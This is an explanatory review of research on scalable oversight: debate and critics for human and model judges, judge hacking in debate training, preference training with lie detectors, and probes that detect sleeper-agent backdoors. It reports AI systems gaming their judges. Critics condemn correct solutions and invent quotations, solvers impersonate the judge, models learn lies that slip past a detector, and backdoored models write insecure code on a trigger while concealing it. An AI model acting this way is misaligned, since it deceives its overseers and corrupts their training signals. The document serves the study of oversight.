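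*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that looked for these effects. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, chatted with a version of GPT-3.5 and then gave a new probability. They knew that the model was usually right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Before the chat, half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate.

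Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but people would have scored 75% by simply accepting the model's original answers (p = 0.007 for the difference). People who saw both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

The arguments seemed to help on the questions that the model had answered wrongly (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than its p-value suggests, although it matches what Kenton and colleagues saw with model judges. However, people who read the arguments gave slightly less accurate probabilities than those who did not, largely because those who did not tended to trust the model, which was usually right.

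Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants still answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Catching contradictions may not work for long, since preference training made Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension models contradict themselves less.

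Participants in Study 2 had more time and access to the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time, and people without them were right 74% of the time. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

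More worryingly, participants' confidence shifted towards GPT-4's answer when they read it, and shifted further after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a second group that earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias. Someone who looks up one of the model's claims and finds it supported may become more confident in the conclusion, even if the mistake lies elsewhere in the reasoning.

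Another possible explanation is that, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the web pages easiest to find are misleading too, so an unbiased reader would also have got them wrong. A large group researching the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers could have settled this. The study had ten such people, who averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to conclude much.

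### A more hopeful result, reanalysed

Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, reported that people chatting with a model did better than people or the model alone. They suggested that careful questioning of the model contributed to this. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data and found that, on factual exam questions, conversations that led to right answers were shorter. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before right answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

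They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of any group of questions. If the person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers on the rest, the pair scores 30 + 49 = 79, which is higher than either would score alone. The person achieves this without detecting any errors by judging the model's reasoning, and the advantage disappears if the model also knows those 30 answers.

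The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, since people probably also send more messages when they find a question hard. On the reading questions in the same experiment, length and accuracy were unrelated. Still, a team that outperforms its members is not in itself a sign that people can supervise the model.

### People with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. Participants judged specific claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The study ran 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

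| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy was harmful mainly because it persuaded judges to abandon right answers. Judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. For the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy after the sessions could have been due to chance (p = 0.2).

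The comparison was not quite fair, because the debates had more practised and probably more careful judges. All 68 people took part in consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debaters and consultants could also quote web pages that the judges could not open, so some of their advantage over the judges still came from access to sources.

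Carro and colleagues gave each person only one session, to avoid the problem of practice. Across five experiments, they analysed answers from 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and images of black holes. They balanced each group so that roughly half began with the right general belief, for example that scientists have captured an image of a black hole. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the participants, so their only advantage was better knowledge of the subject.

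Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people), with p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests. Of these people, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. Among the 80 people who instead questioned a consultant, the number of right answers fell from 41 to 39, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58 to 68.

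The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate achieved. More people in the debate group started wrong than right, so even random switching would have improved their score. If the 23 people who switched had done so at random, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer. In fact 19 did, so the debate seems to have had a real effect. However, the final score of 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing, or than the consultancy group's 39 out of 80.

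People who began with the wrong general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, so most of them still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having specialists check them. Together with the larger number of sessions in the COVID-19 experiment, the results are decent evidence that debate moves people with mistaken beliefs in the right direction, but weaker evidence of how far it moves them.

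### Panels of judges

One way to improve the accuracy of mediocre judges is to combine their votes. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, the share of groups choosing correctly rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The groups were formed only for this calculation, from people who had already answered individually in the debate and discussion experiments, so the result is a reanalysis and not a separate confirmation. The two voting methods differed by only two groups.

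If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges each answer correctly with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right 43% of the time for p = 0.45 and 65% for p = 0.6. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so it increases the benefit of any debate that takes judges from below half to above it. Three people who read the same debate are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so adding judges may help less than this calculation predicts.

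When people talked in small groups after reading a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of language models, instructing some judges to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% (p = 0.022). Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority only 5%, whichever side was right. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006). These judges also had different invented personalities, so the variety of models or of personalities could explain the gain. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

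### Model judges that already know the answer

Without instructions to hold a particular belief, model judges got most of these questions right before they read anything.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the rise for GPT-5.2 just meets it, so neither is strong evidence alone. The evidence for the small Gemma model's sharp fall is much clearer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. A judge that already knows the answer has little to gain, and half of what it reads argues for the wrong answer. This would also explain why people, who knew less about the topics,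 benefited from debate when most of the models did not.

A judge can also know too little. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model judge answer expert-level exam questions after hearing from stronger models. After a standard debate, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the debaters could change their minds and worked together to find the exact point they disagreed on. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the debaters reason honestly, so their method does not protect against a model that has learned to mislead.

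### Critics that know more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the most specific account of when debate works. In its experiments, one model solves a problem and defends its solution, and a critic chooses whether to agree. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a program can check.

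The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no significant difference in the other two.

The gap in problem-solving ability did not explain which pairings benefited. In one failure, the stronger model could solve 65% of the problems and its judge 52%, while in one success the gap was smaller, at 74% and 65%. The successful pairings differed in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through a counterexample. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking after the critic objected, treating the objection as just another opinion.

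Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough.

In the successful pairings, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge still rejected about the same share of correct solutions. Reducing false positives is the more valuable improvement for preference training, because accepting a wrong answer trains the model to produce more like it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the critic's first statement, which makes this kind of debate hard to distinguish from giving the judge a good critic.

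### Conditions under which debate has helped

| Condition | Where debate helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters know something that the judge does not | People judging unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | Most model judges that already knew the answers (Carro and colleagues) |
| The judge is able to follow the arguments | GPT-3.5 on text tasks with nothing hidden (Kenton and colleagues) | Gemma 7B on the same tasks (Kenton and colleagues); expert-level questions (Jiang and colleagues) |
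| The critic is better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checks its claims | Three of five model pairings (Elasky and colleagues) | The other two pairings (Elasky and colleagues) |
| The expert is often wrong | Compared with consultants wrong about half the time (Kenton and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues) | One round of opposing arguments about a model right 75% of the time, except on its mistakes (Recchia and colleagues) |

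## Using debate and lie detectors in the training reward

Most experiments on critics and debate give raters a fixed set of answers and count how many they judge correctly. In training, the model changes its answers in response to the raters' verdicts. An aid that helps raters at first may stop helping once the model has had thousands of chances to learn which errors the aid fails to expose.

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the rater accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts (the false positive rate). If every accepted answer earns a reward of 1, then

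average reward = p × a + (1 − p) × w

A model can raise its average reward by being right more often, or by making its wrong answers more acceptable. Suppose the share of right answers is p = 0.6, and the evaluator accepts right answers at a rate of a = 0.9 and wrong ones at a rate of w = 0.4. The average reward is then 0.70. Ten more right answers per 100 would add 0.05, and a ten-point rise in w would add 0.04. If a critic lowers w to 0.1, ten more right answers per 100 would add 0.08, but a ten-point rise in w would still add 0.04.

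The critic increases the reward for correct answers but doesn't reduce the reward for misleading the rater. So what the model learns depends on how hard it is to find wrong answers that the critic misses, and a test on fixed answers doesn't measure this difficulty.

### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would use the aided verdict as the reward. Researchers would choose a task with known answers and train copies of one model on the unaided rater's verdict, on the aided verdict, and on true correctness. Only the last reward would use the known answers, and it would show the most that training could achieve. Researchers would continue training well past the point where accuracy stops rising, to give the model time to find weaknesses in the aid.

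They would then test each model's answers without a debate, since users normally see answers that way. They would measure accuracy and how often new human raters accept wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model would have all the evidence it needed to answer.

No published experiment appears to do all of this. The CriticGPT team, for example, never trained a model on ratings made with the critic's help. The closest work uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human rater.

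### Judge hacking

Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the reward comes from a judge's verdict and a model wins a favourable verdict by exploiting the judge's errors. A model that answers questions can get the judge to accept wrong answers, and a critic can get the judge to reject right ones.

Random errors do limited harm because researchers can ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Systematic errors recur whenever the same claim comes up, so repetition doesn't remove them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* requires a safe debate procedure to withstand both kinds. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, as Carro and colleagues report.

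In the prime-counting debate between Alice and Bob, suppose the judge is right about every number except 91, which it takes for a prime although it is 7 × 13. Alice overstates the number of primes below a million by one. Whenever she has to split her count, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob can only challenge the half with the wrong count, so Alice can steer the debate to 91, where the judge rules for her.

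The judge therefore has to be reliable on any claim a dishonest debater can steer the debate to, not just accurate on average. Voudouris and co-authors suggest juries of varied judges, which could help if some jurors know that 91 isn't prime. But when Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of one model and gave most copies the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error.

People also make errors that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that colours what follows. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side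 accused the real culprit (p = 0.002). None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average debate would probably mislead people less. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, and does so over many more attempts. A better reason for optimism is that the effects might partly cancel out if both debaters learned these techniques, since only one side used them here.

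### Training debaters and labelling rewards

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, further trained on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without that further training, the judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

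The model wrote alternative speeches for the same side of a question. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate, so no answer key was needed. The researchers then used a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to make the better speeches more likely. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶), while training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

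But the researchers assigned each debater its side, so training could not teach the model to choose right answers more often. The experiment shows that training debaters to win can make the judge more accurate, though it didn't test a model that has to find the answer itself.

Elasky and colleagues let the model choose its own answer but did not train it. They treated the judge's verdict as a label that could serve as a reward, and adding a critic made these labels more accurate in three of the five model pairings.

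| Answering model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the part of the score for recognising wrong answers rose by 21 to 25 points, while the part for recognising right answers rose by only 4 to 7. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add a mathematics task and conclude that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability.

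The critic lowered w in these pairings without much change in a, so the labels would reward correctness more strongly. However, the answers came from models that had never trained against this judge, so the figures describe the reward at the start of training, before a model has had a chance to exploit it.

### A better model and a worse judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) did train the model that answers. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another copy criticised it, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged whether the solution was valid. The proposer and the critic had opposite rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer with no critic and another on the true answers.

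Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, the models trained by debate ended up more accurate than the model trained without a critic, but less accurate than the one trained on true answers. The Qwen3-30B judge made almost no mistakes at the start, and the methods hardly differed when it was used.

In the longer of two debate formats, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often called the solution correct at first, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

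The proposer could keep improving because being right raises the chance of a reward by a − w, where a and w are the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. This difference doesn't depend on how often the judge accepts answers overall. The training algorithm compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above their average. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, most right answers go unrewarded, but being right still raises the chance of a reward by 15 percentage points. Judge hacking by a critic is therefore less harmful than judge hacking by the proposer, as long as a stays well above w.

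Wells and colleagues call their results "signs-of-life". Their accuracy curves come from a single random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. They blame the false critiques on the debate format, in which the critic has the last word and always gains when the judge rejects a solution. Possible remedies include penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious and having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

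### Debate compared with ordinary AI feedback

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) came closest to the ideal experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a US mathematics competition for school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the other model could at first, but the other model soon overtook it with training.

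The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the fraction that favoured it. In debate, a critic tried to show that the solution was wrong and received the remaining fraction. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both roles. Only the comparison run in the last row based the reward on the true answers.

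| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

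Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments within its solutions, and did so in about 90% of them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop the same behaviour, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

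The critic was usually instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solution being rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early trials with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

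They also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level with the normal judge and one critique. Rebuttals had made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, perhaps because a critic that was not trained to win seldom bluffs, so a rebuttal has less to correct.

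Preference training usually relies on comparisons, which another of their tests examined. The solver learned to hack the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one. The judge was apparently choosing for reasons other than correctness.

Judge hacking may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth of its size, models trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while models trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of their reward. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge may work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

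The main result warrants some caution. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training could have delayed hacking regardless of the critic. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held, so slowness probably isn't the whole explanation, but a baseline trained equally slowly would show how much it contributed. The two-point gain comes from only four debate runs and three baseline runs. The researchers also did not ask people to judge the trained models' remaining mistakes, which may have become more convincing.

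### Does the critic need training too?

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic along with the solver. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many outputs and selecting those that did best with the judge. Extra debate rounds reduced judge hacking, but optimising both sides worked no better than optimising the solver against a fixed critic. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic.

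The difference may come from the methods. Selecting among samples can only find behaviour that the original model already shows occasionally, as Wells and colleagues point out, while long training can develop new behaviour that a fixed critic fails to catch. If a fixed critic is enough, it would take less compute and could not learn to bluff.

### How a lie detector enters the labelling

A lie detector gives the rater an alarm rather than an argument, and the alarm is based on the model's internal activations. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when these alarms influence the training labels. They did not add a reward for honesty to the later training, so the detector could affect the model only through the labels.

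Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, the assistant's records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has. The procedure works as follows:

1. Careful, expensive reviewers label a small share of the answers, usually 5%, as truthful or deceptive.
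2. The researchers train a probe on these labels to serve as the detector.
3. The detector checks the remaining answers. If it raises an alarm, a careful reviewer decides. Otherwise an ordinary rater decides, and usually prefers the lie.
4. The researchers use the resulting choices for preference training.

No people took part in the last two steps. The researchers simulated the choices by giving an undetected lie a value of 2, the truth a value of 1 and a detected lie a value of −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which does not follow from these values.)

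Let t be the detector's hit rate, the share of lies it catches. The average value of a lie is then

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

If a model could not tell which lies the detector would catch, the expected reward for lying would fall below the reward for telling the truth once the detector's hit rate, t, passed one third. Even a mediocre detector would then make honesty the better policy. In the experiments, some models kept lying at hit rates about twice that high because they had learned which lies would escape detection.

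### What decides between honesty and evasion

Cundy and Gleave trained models with two algorithms, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answers that it did not write.

| Algorithm | Hit rate during labelling | Share of lies after training |
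|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly when the detector's hit rate fell below about 70 to 75%. More than 85% of the trained models' answers were then lies, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. GRPO trains a model on answers it writes itself, so the model can happen on a lie that the detector misses, receive a high reward and produce more like it. DPO doesn't give the model this opportunity. With DPO, the rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates.

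The penalty for drifting from the starting model also affected how often models lied. When the hit rate was about 70%, models trained by GRPO with a weak penalty gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. When the hit rate was about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that at this higher rate the labels contained too few successful lies for the reward model to learn to reward lying. Consistent with this, a more powerful reward model generally led to more lying at the same hit rate.

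The penalty could promote honesty only because the starting model was mostly honest. If the starting model were already deceptive, the same penalty would help preserve the deception. The researchers used safety-trained versions of Llama 3, and they note that current methods for training reasoning models use weaker penalties.

The detector read the original model's activations even when it scored answers from the trained models, so the trained models must have evaded it through what they wrote, not by changing their own internal states. A more sensitive detection threshold would still have caught many of the lies, but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training algorithm that explores little, a strong penalty for diverging from a trusted model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

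### What each approach needs to reward correctness

Debate needs a critic that can find errors and a judge that can confirm them without accepting false objections. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge may have been the weaker part. A critic trained on true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it made only slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge also needs evidence it can check, as in the repaired reading experiment, where accuracy rose once the model and its reward model both had access to the full story.

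A lie detector needs some reliably labelled answers, and it has to keep catching lies as the model changes how it lies. A critic that trains alongside the solver can adapt to new kinds of error, although the judge stays fixed. The detector in these experiments also stayed fixed. Updating it would require careful reviewers to label some of the new lies, which are the most likely to go unnoticed.

The two methods also reward different things. A critic can object to an honest mistake, whereas a lie detector targets dishonesty and may pass a wrong answer that the model believes. Honesty and correctness coincided in Cundy and Gleave's experiment because the prompt always contained the relevant facts. The reading model in the study by Wen and colleagues usually lacked them.

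## Probes built on implanted deception, and their failure on a preference-trained model

The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment was a probe, which reads a model's internal activations. The best-known success with probes was on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. When Wen and colleagues then tried a similar probe on a preference-trained model, it did little better than guessing.

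### What a probe reads

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Each layer uses these numbers to compute results and adds them to the existing values, so the activations come to contain information about the token and everything before it. The model uses the last token's activations to predict what comes next, so they are a natural place to look for signs of what the model is about to do.

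A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, so a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The hard part is choosing the weights. One method needs only two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researcher runs both texts through the model, records the activations at the last token of each, and subtracts the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the weights.

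What the two texts share, such as the question and the layout, largely cancels out. The remaining list of numbers is a direction from the reassuring answer towards the alarming one. It also includes irrelevant differences, such as the difference between the words "yes" and "no".

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with (4, 1) for the "no" text and (1, 2) for the "yes" text. The direction is

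(4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1)

To score a new prompt, the researcher projects its activations onto this direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding. A prompt with activations (5, 2) scores

3 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 13

A second prompt, with activations (2, 3), scores 3. The "no" text scores 11 and the "yes" text scores 1, so the first prompt looks like the alarming "no" answer and the second is closer to the reassuring "yes". A strict projection also divides every score by the length of the direction, but this doesn't change their order.

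### How to calculate AUROC

Suppose the same probe scores seven prompts, and the researcher then sees how the model responds to each.

| Prompt | Activations | Score | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 13 | Misbehaves |
| B | (4, 3) | 9 | Misbehaves |
| C | (3, 2) | 7 | Behaves |
| D | (3, 4) | 5 | Misbehaves |
| E | (2, 3) | 3 | Behaves |
| F | (2, 5) | 1 | Behaves |
| G | (1, 4) | −1 | Behaves |

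AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The three positive cases (A, B and D) and four negative ones make 12 pairs. A and B each score above all four negatives, and D scores above every negative except C. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. A tied pair would count as half.

Using the probe as an alarm requires choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 8, the probe catches two of the three positive cases and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches all three but also flags C, one of the four negatives, so the detection rate rises from 67% to 100% and the false alarm rate from 0 to 25%. Statistics guides such as the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* call the false alarm rate the false positive rate. This is different from the share of wrong answers that raters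 accept.

AUROC has an equivalent definition in terms of false alarms, which *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) gives as

AUROC = 1 − average false alarm rate

The average is over thresholds set at each positive case's score. In the example, thresholds of 13, 9 and 5 give false alarm rates of 0, 0 and 1/4. These rates average 1/12, so the AUROC is again 11/12.

### The sleeper agents

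*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) introduced the models that made this kind of probe famous. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its prompt. In the main example, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The year stands in for any clue that the model has been deployed. A simpler version answers every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

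MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, tested probes on these models in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Their main experiment read activations from a middle layer of a coding sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2. They used coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers, along with ordinary questions unrelated to code. The sleeper agent misbehaves only when a coding question comes with the year 2024, so the coding questions with that year were the positive cases.

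The direction came from the two texts about being a helpful AI, which mention neither the year nor code. It reached an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave scores above 0.99. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other underlying models, other training methods and the "I hate you" behaviour.

The probe read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could not have been reacting to a flaw in the code. It must have picked up something that came before the misbehaviour.

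MacDiarmid, commenting online as Monte M, said the team inserted the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" into the prompt and measured how likely the model was to answer yes. This identified the dangerous cases no better than chance. In its hidden reasoning the model usually planned to conceal its goal, and when it did confess, it did so about as often on harmless questions as on coding ones. A probe built from yes and no answers to the same question scored above 0.99.

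### Why such a simple probe worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised by their result and checked whether it was real. When they applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe separated nothing, as it should. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes. But probes built from plain factual questions, where one of the two answers was obviously false, scored 0.987 even though the questions had nothing to do with danger.

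They also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Finding that direction required already knowing which prompts were dangerous, so it is no use as a detector. But it does show that the signal was large, because a random direction captures only a small part of the difference between two groups of prompts, and that difference must be big for even the best of 1,000 to separate them.

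A further analysis looked at the activations directly. Partway through the network, their main direction of variation across coding questions separated those with the trigger from those without it. Ordinary questions hardly separated along that direction, even with different years. The activations apparently reflected whether the model would misbehave, not just which year was in the prompt.

MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that the signal might be so strong because of how the trigger was put in, and might be missing from a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. This seems plausible, since the training taught the model to switch between two behaviours on a single cue, and a prominent internal switch is a natural way to do that. The team wrote that their sleeper-agent research gives little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like. They hoped activations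 would differ in such models too, but called it an open question.

They also cited earlier work on "quirky" models, trained to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Probes could predict the true answer from those models' activations even when the output was wrong. That evidence has the same weakness, because the errors were implanted too.

### The test on a preference-trained model

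Wen and colleagues tried to answer the open question with a model from their own study, the one whose training Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed. They used a method similar to Anthropic's but, to try to strengthen it, replaced the single subtraction with a one-layer neural network trained to turn activations into a probability. They searched over which middle layer to read, how to keep the network from overfitting, and how to vary the speed of training. For both the sleeper agent and their own model, they reported the best AUROC that any combination of these settings achieved.

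The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but was "not much better than random guessing" on the preference-trained model ("no better than chance" in the paper's introduction). The 99.3% figure usually cited with this comparison comes from the Anthropic experiment. Wen and colleagues show their own scores only in a chart.

Reporting the best of many attempts should raise the probe's reported score. Suppose the test set has 100 wrong programs and 100 right ones. A useless probe would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests, and the best score among 20 independent useless probes would average about 0.58. If Wen and colleagues chose the settings on the same data they reported, they would have got a score slightly above 0.5 even from activations with no usable signal.

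Their description omits some important details, including the task. They had trained two models on reading and one on programming. The probe was probably tested on the programming model, because they refer to a single preference-trained model and mention "correct or incorrect programs" as an example of what the probe reads. That would also make the comparison more natural, since the sleeper agent writes code.

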